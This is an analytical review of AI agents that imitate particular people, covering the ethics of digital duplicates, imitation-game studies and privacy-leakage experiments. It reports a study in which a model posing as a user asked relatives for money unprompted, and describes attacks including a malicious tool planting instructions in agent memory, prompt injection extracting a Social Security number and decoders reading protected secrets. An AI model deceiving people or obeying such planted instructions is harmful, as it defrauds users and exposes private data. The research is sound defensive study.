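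Branwen's main safeguard is that the agent asks when it is unsure, but here it may be fairly sure. Even if it asks, Nadia would probably say yes on Saturday afternoon and no on Sunday morning. Her answer depends heavily on when the agent asks, and the agent then trains on whichever answer it gets.

His principles don't settle the matter. Mental sovereignty rules out guidance that does not come from the user, but the craving and the resolution both come from Nadia. Self-actualisation seems to favour the resolution, and in her case most people would agree. That principle is less helpful to someone losing their faith or ending a marriage. As the same reader points out, such a person would want help to stay at one time and help to leave later.

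Nadia could give the agent a standing order to decline every bet, even if she tells it otherwise on a match day. That is probably the best answer, and nothing in Branwen's design prevents it. But a personalised assistant could follow the same order without reading any of her old messages. The order protects her because she can state, check and change it, while her eight years of messages would mostly lead the agent towards betting.

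Branwen's argument is much stronger when the user sees the result before it takes effect. If he reads an essay and agrees with it before publishing it, he loses only a few minutes when the prediction is wrong. The argument is weakest when the agent acts alone in an area where the user hopes to change his behavior.

### The echo chamber

Several readers worried that an agent built to imitate its user would agree with them too readily. One had fine-tuned models to match his own behaviour and found the results extremely biased. He concluded that matching a person's wishes can't be separated from flattering them. This is one man's experience, and in principle an accurate copy need not flatter, since a copy of someone who criticises themselves harshly should criticise them harshly too.

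A harder problem is that the copy shares the user's blind spots. If a manager attributes every complaint to his colleagues' envy, his copy would fluently do the same, perhaps adding examples he had forgotten. One reader suggested a "Guardian Devil" that argues against the user's plans. Another had reduced a chatbot's flattery by telling it where he needed to be challenged, but doubted that most people know themselves well enough to do this.

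Branwen has a method for getting a model to ask him hard questions. He has it read an essay or interview, draft many questions, imagine several answers to each, and then ask him the most interesting one. He often needs a break after answering. He developed this method with general chatbots, which did not need to resemble him, so his experience is a reason to keep an outsider involved.

He would also let people delegate political participation to an agent. The agent would take part in far more public decisions than any citizen has time for, and consult its user only when uncertain. This might well increase the user's influence. But the user would have fewer arguments that might change their mind, and an agent trained on their old opinions would be unlikely to predict such a change.

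### Who tells the user's story

Philosophers who study self-narratives offer a different criticism. Byrne (2024), in *Narrative deference*, describes how an ill person may let a parent, doctor or partner tell part of their life story for them. According to Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Byrne defines this as deferring to someone who has more authority over an experience that is central to one's life story. Asking an old classmate which year you both graduated doesn't count.

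In one of Byrne's cases, a young man remembers little of being assaulted by his father as a child. He asks his mother what happened and how it shaped his character. Her account makes sense to him, and he relies on it in his relationships. In another case, a woman who has seizures depends on her partner to tell her when one is coming and what she seems to be feeling, and this affects what she tells her psychiatrist.

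Deference of this kind can help people make sense of a frightening experience or keep the peace with a carer. But the mother's own experiences may lead her to blame her son's temper on his father's bad influence, and if he defers to her, he may miss a better explanation. Memory loss makes deference more likely, but people can defer without it. The son need only trust his mother more than himself on this subject, even if he doesn't trust her in general. Each time he defers, he may trust his own judgement a little less, which makes him more likely to defer again.

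Osler thinks people may defer to chatbots too, because a chatbot seems like both another person and an impartial machine. But she notes that a chatbot wasn't present for the events, so it can't supply memories as a mother can. An imitation agent comes closer, because it has the user's archive. Suppose a man asks his agent why he left his first job. It finds the messages he sent his parents that spring and answers, in his own voice, that he was bored. In fact his supervisor had bullied him, and he had been too ashamed to write it down. A mother who got this wrong would be offering her own opinion, but the agent's answer sounds like his own memory, so he may not notice that he has deferred to it.

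Some software influences the stories people tell about themselves, even though they didn't ask it to. Cadelo (2026), in *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self*, argues that recommendation algorithms arrange a person's experiences into a coherent pattern, which helps form their identity. Osler calls one version of this narrative railroading. If someone watches a few pottery videos, TikTok shows them more, and a passing interest may become part of who they think they are. In the paper that introduced the term, Osler argues that people and surroundings can, to varying degrees, narrow the stories someone can tell about themselves.

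An imitation agent could make it harder for its user to change, because it speaks to other people in his name. Suppose a man's archive contains 10,000 messages from years when he put his career first, and he then decides that his work matters less to him. Over the next year, his friends receive 1,000 messages under his name. If he writes them all, his new attitude can show in about 9% of the archive. If the agent writes 900 of them in the old manner and then trains on everything sent, the new attitude can show in less than 1%, and his friends go on treating him as someone who puts his career first. A builder could prevent much of this by training only on text the user wrote or corrected, but the friends would still have read the agent's 900 messages.

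A detailed record can also support someone. Osler cites the philosopher Anna Bortolan, who suggests that stored memories can help someone with depression hold on to a sense of themselves that they can't reach at the time. A mood diary might show that earlier bad periods passed within weeks. But Osler points out that years of diaries recording depression may also make it harder for someone to begin a story in which they are happy. Whether an archive helps could depend on whether the person wants to return to an earlier self or leave it behind.

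Osler also worries about the opposite, that a compliant chatbot will confirm whatever story its user prefers. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in 2021 after he tried to break into Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika chatbot companion had reassured him of his abilities. He was later diagnosed with psychosis. The companion did not imitate him, so the case is only indirect evidence about imitation agents.

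An imitation agent could be both too authoritative and too agreeable. Suppose a selfish man describes himself as self-sacrificing in the autobiography he gives his agent. Months later he asks the agent why his marriage failed, and it replies that he gave too much. He takes this as confirmation from a system that has read ten years of his messages, although it may only be repeating his autobiography. Friends are a better check because they have their own memories of him, and some will disagree.

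### Cloud-Otto

So far, the agent has changed only when its user changed it. Osler retells a case by the philosopher Robert Clowes in which the agent can change without its user changing it. The case adapts a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and should count as part of his mind.

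Clowes's Cloud-Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. The company upgrades the app and introduces a subscription without Otto noticing. The free version no longer stores personal preferences and recommends popular tourist sights instead. Otto follows the new list as he followed the old one. He can't easily discover the change, because he relied on the app to remember the places he liked.

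A provider could do much the same to an imitation agent without touching the archive. A new model given the same messages might make the user sound a little more cautious, or more willing to spend money. Branwen accepts that his agents would need regular upgrades to keep up with attackers. His own customers would also pay him a subscription. He wants founders to hold special voting shares so that investors can't divert the company from its purpose, and says the company could release most or all of its software. The shares would protect users from investors but not from the founders. Open software would help more, if users could take their archive and trained model elsewhere.

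### When copy and person drift apart

The user will change even if the provider leaves everything as it is. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes harmless drift from a more serious kind.

The harmless kind begins as soon as the copy exists, because from then on different things happen to the copy and to the person. Brunet compares this to identical twins. It also means that nobody should judge a copy by whether it makes the same choice the person made six months later, because the person might easily have chosen differently too, as Park and colleagues' participants sometimes did when they answered the same survey twice. Brunet proposes a standard he calls climate fidelity, by analogy with weather, which can't be forecast a year ahead although the climate can. A good copy should match

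P(response | history, context),

which is the probability of each response the person might give, in view of what has happened to them and the situation they are in.

The serious kind of drift arises because a person and a copy face different consequences. A woman who breaks a promise has to live with the result and may become more careful, but an operator can reset a copy. Brunet conjectures that over a long period this will make the copy behave unlike a person, but only if the copy has information about whether it can be reset and acts on it, events have lasting effects on something that guides its behaviour, the people dealing with it test it over a long time, and the signs of having something to lose are hard to fake. He called an earlier version of this claim a theorem but has since withdrawn that description. As far as he knows, nobody has had judges deal with a copy for weeks or months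 to see when they detect it. He thinks copies limited to one task and a short life would avoid much of the difficulty.

Nadia may have given up betting because she lost her savings and saw her sister's face when she admitted it. Her agent has at most a description of that evening. Continual training would narrow the gap only as far as she writes such things down. Climate fidelity would not be enough for her either, since an agent that matched her climate perfectly would bet on some Saturdays.

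### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm ask when it is acceptable to make personalised digital duplicates, their term for partial recreations of real people that can act with some independence. In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2024), Danaher introduces their "minimally viable permissibility principle", which they designed to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. Under this principle, making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions.

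| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty for an imitation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person copied knows who is copying them and why, and can withdraw at any time | New models and new uses keep changing what they agreed to |
| Positive value | At least a small benefit that others could recognise as one | Few; private amusement is enough |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with a duplicate | The agent writes under the user's name |
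| Mitigation | Somebody takes suitable steps to reduce the risks | Files are easy to copy and hard to recall |
| No need for the real person | The situation does not call for the user's own presence | Family and friends may want the user's attention |

Danaher and Nyholm illustrate the last condition with a man who sends his duplicate to chat with his wife each evening because he is busy. Even a perfect imitation would not help, since she partly wants him to listen. They accept that customs may change. Some cultures consider it respectful to hire mourners for a parent's funeral, and people may one day feel the same about sending a duplicate.

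A chatbot that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett passes their test because Dennett agreed to it and the researchers used it openly and for limited purposes. Branwen's agent would have more trouble passing. If he publishes its essays unchanged, transparency seems to require telling readers who wrote them. He might not get much credit for the essays either. Danaher and Nyholm draw on work suggesting that people readily blame someone for harm done by their AI but are slower to praise them for what it does well.

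The consent condition covers only the person copied. Correspondents whose messages went into the archive would have to rely on the mitigation condition, which Danaher and Nyholm consider the hardest to meet. Danaher sums up the risks as significant and hard to mitigate. He has declined to be duplicated, according to the notes to Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*. His refusal is consistent with the principle, under which a permissible duplicate may still be a bad idea.

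Nyholm has since developed a broader framework with 22 other researchers in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). They weigh harm and proportionality, and argue that values such as transparency and authenticity vary in importance between contexts such as medicine and entertainment. They conclude that duplicates should be tools for particular contexts and not general-purpose technologies. This conflicts with Branwen's plan for one agent that can do everything its user needs. Nadia's case supports their conclusion, since an agent that only drafted her work emails would never have to answer her friend.

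Philosophers also disagree about whether copies make the original person less valuable. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, Danaher and Nyholm (2024) argue that copies may reduce a person's instrumental scarcity. For example, a popular tutor's duplicate can teach any number of students. But they argue that copies don't reduce a person's intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it. *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) replies that the supposed loss of value is unsupported. In *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, Sweeney argues that avatars can't make people less scarce but can still undermine the value of their uniqueness.

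### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Branwen's claim about manipulation is the easiest to test. Researchers could give the same model either a general assistant's personality or one person's, then attack both versions. They would need to include attacks disguised as facts about the user, since ordinary commands would test only the weakness he set out to fix. They could also recruit people who have recently made a resolution and count how often an agent trained on each person's archive consults that person before breaking the resolution. Existing experiments address the broader question of whether agents serve their users' interests.

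Deference would take longer to measure. A study could ask people about events in their own past, show them their agent's account, and see how often they abandon a correct answer for the agent's mistaken one. It would have to follow them for months, because Byrne is concerned about a slow loss of self-trust. It would also need care, because some participants might leave with a false memory. Brunet proposes tests of drift that last from ten minutes to six months, with strangers, colleagues and people close to the person as judges.

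Nadia could use evidence to learn which agent would make her bet less, but not to decide whether an agent should obey what she wants on Saturday or what she decided two weeks earlier. Evidence also couldn't settle how much of their own life a person should run. A study might find that people with guardian angels get more done, lose less money and feel more satisfied. Someone who thinks people should make their own important decisions could accept all of those findings and still object if the agent had been making those decisions.

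## Experiments on how closely models imitate particular people

A good imitation of someone can deceive people. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude access to one person's messages and prompted it to pose as that person and ask for money. It wrote to "mom" about a car crash, apologised about the car that both parents had helped to buy, and asked for help with more than $2,000 of medical bills. Many of the tested models refused when asked directly to do this, but when the researchers supplied the name of a payment account, models asked for money without being told to.

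*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' answers with those of language-model copies of them. In one comparison, the copies rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on their privacy than the people did. An agent with the same tendency might accept terms that its user would refuse.

Some researchers measure how closely a model imitates a person by asking the person's friends to tell the two apart in conversation. Others give the person and the model the same questionnaire and compare their answers.

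### The Personal Imitation Game

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanged written messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man pretending to be her, and tried to identify the woman. Turing then proposed replacing the man with a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game, which keeps the three players but requires them to know one another. The target chats naturally while the impersonator pretends to be the target. The interrogator talks to both in one chat room, where they appear as X and Y, and after at most ten minutes must say which is the target.

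Personal questions would make identifying the target too easy, so the players planned a rescue together instead. They had to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. In the games without a machine, a correct guess earned the interrogator and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10.

Ten groups of three people who knew each other well played first, taking turns in each role. The interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds. Those in the closest group were wrong every time, while those in the next two closest groups were right every time. Close friends may be harder to fool but also better at imitating, though ten groups are too few to be sure.

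Next, 20 friends of the lead author played three rounds in pairs, without knowing that one player would be the system built from his messages. In the first round, the author was absent. The system posed as him, one friend imitated him, and the other friend chose between them. The second round had no machine and served to keep up the deception. In the third, each friend chatted separately with the real author and the system.

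| The interrogator's choice | Result | 95% confidence interval | How often coin tosses would be at least as uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target or a human impersonator | Right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%) | 39–73% | 58% |
| The system or a friend imitating the author | Chose the system in 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% | 34% |
| The author or the system | Chose the author in 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% | 26% |

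By the usual convention, none of these results differs from chance, because coin tosses would produce one at least as uneven 5% of the time or more. The lowest counts that would have met the convention are 21 of 30, 9 of 10 and 15 of 20.

This doesn't prove that people were guessing, because the true rate at which friends pick the author over the system could be anywhere from slightly under half to slightly over four-fifths. The system might be indistinguishable from him or fairly easy to detect. The human games also make the 7-of-10 result less impressive. If people can hardly tell a friend from another friend's imitation after talking about an elephant for ten minutes, the game may be too hard to reveal much about any impersonator.

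Comparing the two machine rounds is also risky, because by the final round every friend had read the system's messages and half had spent a round imitating the author. The author was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each one.

The study had only one target, so it can show that such a system is possible, but not how well it would work for other people. The target had also built the system and chosen the judges from his friends, and few people have an archive as large as his. Still, 14 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had not suspected any player of being an AI. The study did not test a version without the archive, so it is unclear how much of the system's success came from his private messages, including the old conversations in every prompt, and how much came from the model's general skill at chat.

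The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired. Models have improved a lot, so its failures are weak evidence of what a current model would get wrong.

### How friends recognised the system

The system copied the author's habits but overused them. Friends noticed too many emojis and the same pair in message after message. One saw three messages that opened with "Yo bruh" and had the same format. Another pointed out that the author usually writes "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the system used it far too early.

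A likely reason is that the prompt listed his habits. A person may use a phrase once in fifty messages, but a model will use it more often if the prompt mentions it. A longer list might therefore make the imitation worse.

The system also failed to do things that friends expected of him. When one friend called it incompetent, it did not push back, although the author would have. The prompt may be partly to blame, since it told the model to stay on topic. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, and this helped the friend identify him. The system was given the same exchange but did not pick up on it. In another game, it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason. It also repeated itself, although the prompt forbade repeated messages.

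The early prototypes were reserved when built from family messages and flirtatious when built from dating messages. Wellyanto and colleagues mention this contrast as an impression and did not measure it, but it fits common experience. The author has no single manner for a system to copy. His friends could judge only how he behaves with friends, so a copy that satisfied them might still seem wrong to his family.

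### Judges who know the person

Strangers are much easier to satisfy than friends. Guo and colleagues put 60 questions to the volunteer whose messages they had used, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions. For each question, judges saw the volunteer's reply mixed with replies from five versions of the model, and ranked all six by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

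The strangers ranked one of the artificial versions above the volunteer's real replies. The friends chose the real replies most often, by a margin over the best imitation that was too large to attribute to chance. The study had only one volunteer, and the judges read single replies without holding a conversation. Even so, a provider that tests its agents on paid raters who have never met the user will probably overestimate how closely the agents imitate that user. People who don't know the user, such as new customers or dating matches, have little chance of noticing that the messages they receive are imitations.

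Shi and colleagues tested imitations of 12 people on 114 judges who had some acquaintance with those people. A judge chatted for three minutes with either the person or a model, then decided whether the chat partner was human.

| Partner | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| The real person | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, without memory | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
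| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |

The best copy was much less convincing than the real people, but judges also mistook the real people for machines almost three times in ten. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties who had used AI before, so other people might be easier to fool. Even close friends and siblings did badly at spotting the copies if they seldom texted the person being imitated.

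These percentages can't be compared with those from the Personal Imitation Game, because Shi and colleagues' judges could call every partner human, while Wellyanto and colleagues' interrogators had to reject one of two players.

Judges couldn't identify the models by asking "Are you AI?", because the models stayed in character. They did better by asking about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about conditions where the person was. These questions are less useful now, because an agent that can search the web can find out about the halftime show, and one on the user's phone may know where the user is.

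Shi and colleagues left out the messages of everyone who had not agreed to take part, and their best copies still passed for the real person in 44% of chats. A builder working with recent conversations can therefore respect refusals and still produce a convincing copy. This does not solve the problem of getting permission for a decade-old archive, because the study used volunteers whose friends the researchers could reach.

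### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Shi and colleagues' small fine-tuned model imitated people more closely than much larger models that worked from a prompt. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished, professional replies. Claude was better at abbreviations and casual phrasing, but all three were too enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models sounded more like the person, though they sometimes changed the subject or their opinion mid-conversation. Training cost less than $5.

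The comparison was not quite fair to prompting. The prompted models received one hand-picked stretch of chat, 15 to 38 messages long, as a sample of style, while the fine-tuned models trained on hundreds or thousands of examples. With 500 examples, the fine-tuned model passed 25% of the time, no better than Claude. Its pass rate rose to 35% with 4,000 examples and 44% with the full history. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from seeing more of the person's writing. The system in the Personal Imitation Game put far more messages into its prompt, but nobody has compared it with a model fine-tuned to imitate the same man.

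Adding memory to the fully trained model raised its pass rate by two points, well within the margin of error. Memory seemed to help with personal subjects such as a favourite holiday, where ratings of how human the model seemed rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. On general subjects such as pineapple on pizza, ratings fell slightly because the model sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

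This broadly agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning captures tone while retrieval and memory capture opinions. In direct comparisons, friends ranked fine-tuning above retrieval 61% of the time and the combination above retrieval alone 69% of the time.

More data does not always make the imitation closer. Guo and colleagues gave their best version the most recent year of messages, then the most recent two, and so on up to ten. The overlap between its wording and the volunteer's real replies increased until about eight years, then levelled off or fell slightly. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, and the experiment covered only one person. But if the pattern is common, a builder could delete the oldest messages, whose writers are the hardest to trace, without making the imitation worse.

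### Copies that answer questionnaires

An agent that makes decisions for its user needs the right answers as well as the right tone. Park and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. Their copies were 69.4% accurate when based on an interview alone and 72.8% accurate when the person's other survey answers were added. Participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later. Copies given only demographic facts scored 60.4%, barely above the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most popular answer, so they reflected almost nothing specific to the individual.

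A fifth of each interview provided most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted the rest, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

The copies were poor at predicting how participants played five economic games for real money. In these games, participants decided, for example, how much to give to a stranger or whether to cooperate with one. Copies given the interview and survey did no better than copies given only demographic facts, and no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

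Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and another owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

Peng and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and views, and made a copy of each person by putting all of that person's answers in a model's prompt. Nearly 1,800 people then took part in 19 new studies, and their copies answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

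The correlation between the copies' answers and the people's averaged 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement about who scores higher and lower, and 0 is none. Copies given only demographic facts reached 0.15. The full copies scored 74.8% on closeness to the person's actual answer and the demographic copies scored 74.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Copies given a summary about a tenth as long as the original answers did about as well as those given the full set.

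### Why both results can be right

The two accuracy scores, 72.8% and 74.8%, measure different things. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on their main survey. Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, so a copy that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83% on that question. Random answers would score 35% on the first measure and 63% on the second.

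Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a copy rates chocolate 6, bread 5, sprouts 3 and liver 2 for everybody. Most people prefer chocolate to liver, so the copy's ratings will correlate highly with almost anyone's across the four foods. But because those ratings are the same for everyone, they don't show who likes liver more than other people do. Peng and colleagues calculated their figure of 0.20 across people for each question. They point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study instead calculated correlations across questions for each person.

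In Park and colleagues' economic games, how well the copies matched people depended on whether the correlation was calculated across all five games or within each one. Across the games, the choices of copies built from demographic data had a correlation of 0.56 with the person's own choices, compared with 0.45 for copies built from interviews and surveys. Within each game, where the copy had to predict who would be more generous than others, the average correlations fell to 0.04 and 0.11. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44 on that stricter test.

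The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference, however. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues also compared people on each survey question and found correlations of 0.64 for questions with graded answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. Their method estimates the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, which usually gives higher figures than an ordinary correlation, but these are still far above 0.20.

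Much of the rest probably comes from which questions the researchers asked. Park and colleagues' survey covers long-standing matters such as politics, religion and family, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. The team removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions. Even so, they estimate that participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and said enough to infer the answer to about four in ten more.

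Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, where old answers are less informative. They trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29, so no copy could be expected to do very well with that information. GPT-4.1, which they used for their main results, did better overall than the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

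So a copy is more likely to be right about what its user has believed for years than about what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. This is a problem for an agent that acts alone, because its user has left the fewest instructions for unfamiliar situations.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the copies' errors. Park and colleagues later checked for the same patterns in their own copies.

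| Distortion | Peng and colleagues' copies | Park and colleagues' copies, with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Closer to the model's answers without any personal data than to the person's | Agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the model's impersonal answers 64% |
| Stereotyping | Closer to a copy with demographic facts alone than to the person | Agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic copy 69% |
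| Uneven accuracy | Better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | Gaps by education and income smaller than with demographic facts alone |
| Ideological leanings | More favourable to people, and to technology, than the people were | Almost no partisan leaning, but somewhat more trust in other people |
| Excessive rationality | Near-perfect factual knowledge and more calculating choices | No improvement in economic games |

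Richer data therefore reduced several of the distortions on familiar survey questions but did not remove them. The improvement was narrow. For example, Park and colleagues' copies resembled the individual more than the demographic stereotype only when the model had both the interview and the survey. With only one of these, the copies still leaned slightly towards the stereotype.

Imitations can also lack individuality in conversation. When Guo and colleagues asked their volunteer to choose between the opportunities of big cities and the slower life of small ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The fine-tuned version without retrieval or memory replied that it was a tough question and both had their appeal. A reply like that would leave out a user's firm opinions, and a friend who received it might think the user had become less opinionated.

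Park and colleagues' copies were also more consistent than the people they imitated. When both were asked the same survey questions twice, the copies gave the same answer about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the participants. This falls short of Brunet's climate fidelity, which requires a copy to vary as the person does. Someone undecided about a question would get a copy that answers it the same way almost every time.

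In Wellyanto and colleagues' human games, most groups relied on word choice, typing habits and signs of diligence or sociability to identify each other, and rarely on values or preferences. Planning an elephant rescue gives people little occasion to reveal their values, so the result may understate how well friends know each other's opinions. But if people recognise each other mainly by manner, friends may not notice when an agent gets its user's opinions wrong, because the familiar voice would make those opinions easier to believe.

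## Experiments on what personal information leaks or can be inferred

A model can leak the private information that makes its imitation of the user convincing. It may repeat a secret to the wrong person, or an outsider may get it to reveal what it has stored. If the builder fine-tuned the model on the user's messages, someone with access to it may be able to tell which messages the builder used, or recover parts of them. A model can also infer facts that the user never stated. Researchers have tested all four risks, though mostly with personalised assistants and invented users.

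### Private facts in ordinary replies

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether an AI assistant's reply revealed a secret directly and what the recipient could guess from it. Most tests of AI assistants look only for the secret itself, so they would have passed the reply in which Lena's brother's agent suggested skipping the wine without mentioning that she had stopped drinking.

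Huang and colleagues gave five current models the memory of an invented person. The memory held 27 harmless statements about the person's background and habits, plus three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as pregnancy, religion or debt. Each model then answered a routine request, for example about a conference hotel or a company dinner. The researchers scored only requests that the model could fulfil without using the sensitive fact. Another model read the reply and made up to three guesses about the person's private life. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the guesser's success rate on replies written without the sensitive records.

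Each model wrote five replies per case, and the case counted as a leak if any of the five gave the fact away.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: stated | Ordinary prompt: guessed | Privacy prompt: stated | Privacy prompt: guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
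| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt was an instruction to include only the personal details the recipient needed. With it, three of the five models almost never stated the fact outright, and all five completed almost as many tasks as they did without it. But the guesser could still work out the fact in 16% to 37% of cases.

Many of these leaks happened when the models tried to be helpful. A model booking a room for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, when it could have just asked whether the room had a fridge. More reasoning did not solve the problem. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced how often it stated the fact from 18.1% to 4.9% of cases, but the guesser's first guess was still right 35.4% of the time, down from 42.2%.

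The guesser was a language model instructed to look for secrets, so it probably noticed more than a busy hotel clerk would. A mother or a colleague might notice things the guesser missed, because they can combine the reply with what they already know.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of disclosing something it shouldn't, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful disclosure in *n* replies is

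1 − (1 − 0.01)^n,

which is about 63% for 100 replies. An agent that answers 20 messages a day would send that many in five days.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks accumulate across tasks. They invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, and had models write messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as negotiating a lease or applying for a loan. They calculated the share of each person's facts that the model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When GPT-5 did each task five times, the share reached 25.1%.

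Neither increase fits the simple formula. If every fact had the same independent 0.1% risk of leaking in each task, only 3.9% would have leaked after 40 tasks. The real figure was higher, most likely because some tasks are much riskier than others. For instance, a letter to a financial aid office has to include some financial details, and GPT-5 often added others that the office did not need. In the repeated runs, if every fact had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking each time, five runs would have exposed about 40% of them. The real figure was lower, which suggests that GPT-5 often leaked the same facts again.

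An agent's real replies depend on one another because they come from the same model, archive and instructions, so one badly labelled note can cause leaks in many of them. A recipient who notices a hint may also ask about it in the next message. Suppose one agent in ten has a fault that makes it leak in 10% of its replies, while the other nine never leak. The average risk is 1% per reply, but after each agent has sent 100 replies, only about 10% of users have had any leaks, with about ten each.

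GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the researchers filled its memory with more facts that the recipient should not learn, and a personal archive also accumulates such facts over time. GPT-5 is now an old model. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the best current models state fewer secrets outright, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

*PrivacyBench* (2025) found that, in longer conversations, personalised assistants without explicit safeguards leaked secrets in 15.8% of cases. Showing users every draft would catch some of these leaks, but *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) found that people often miss such leaks.

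### Getting text out of the agent's memory

An outsider may also try to extract what the agent has stored. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that someone who could only send messages to an agent could get it to reveal private records of earlier exchanges. Companies now commonly keep each user's memory separate, so a stranger's request searches only the stranger's own records.

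This separation works for an assistant that talks only to its user. But an imitation agent that answers other people has to search its user's archive, the records that the separation was meant to protect, whenever one of them writes, even a stranger.

Separate memories are not enough to protect personal information, even in ordinary assistants. Many agents use outside services, or tools, for tasks such as checking the weather or booking an appointment, and may pass them details from memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, built a malicious tool whose replies contained instructions for the agent to send it more of these details. The instructions stayed in the agent's memory and continued to work after the original request. In simulations with GPT-5 mini, the tool collected 80% of the stored records when there was no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47%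 when they triggered it only 20 times. Any service connected to an imitation agent might therefore obtain the archive.

A model can also leak a secret while refusing to reveal it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused every direct request. But their answers to unrelated, harmless prompts varied slightly with the number, and the researchers trained decoders to recognise the differences. The decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets from Opus. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, resisted the attack on secrets of four or more digits.

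Fairoze and colleagues think this happens because a model avoids writing a value it has been told to protect, and that avoidance reveals the value. Stricter instructions can therefore make the leak worse. A decoder identified the digits no better than chance when Opus was given a one-line instruction, but got 64% of them right when Opus was given a long confidentiality policy.

The method is limited as a way to read someone's archive. The attacker must know which model the agent uses and how long the secret is, and the agent's instructions must name what to protect. Most private facts are also less clear-cut than a number. When the researchers used the method to detect 15 kinds of fact, such as health conditions and financial events, it flagged 64% of the facts that were true of a person and about 32% of those that were not. This is clearly better than guessing, but a flag is weak evidence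 about any one person.

An attacker who can plant instructions in what the agent reads can extract much more. Fairoze and colleagues recovered a full Social Security number this way from a personal agent running on Opus in about 74% of trials.

### What a fine-tuned model reveals about its training data

Fine-tuning raises a different question, which is whether someone can tell that a particular message was in the training data. Researchers call the attempt membership inference. A strong recent method comes from Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original one. For each token *x* in a text, it calculates

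δ = log p(*x* | earlier tokens, fine-tuned model) − log p(*x* | earlier tokens, original model).

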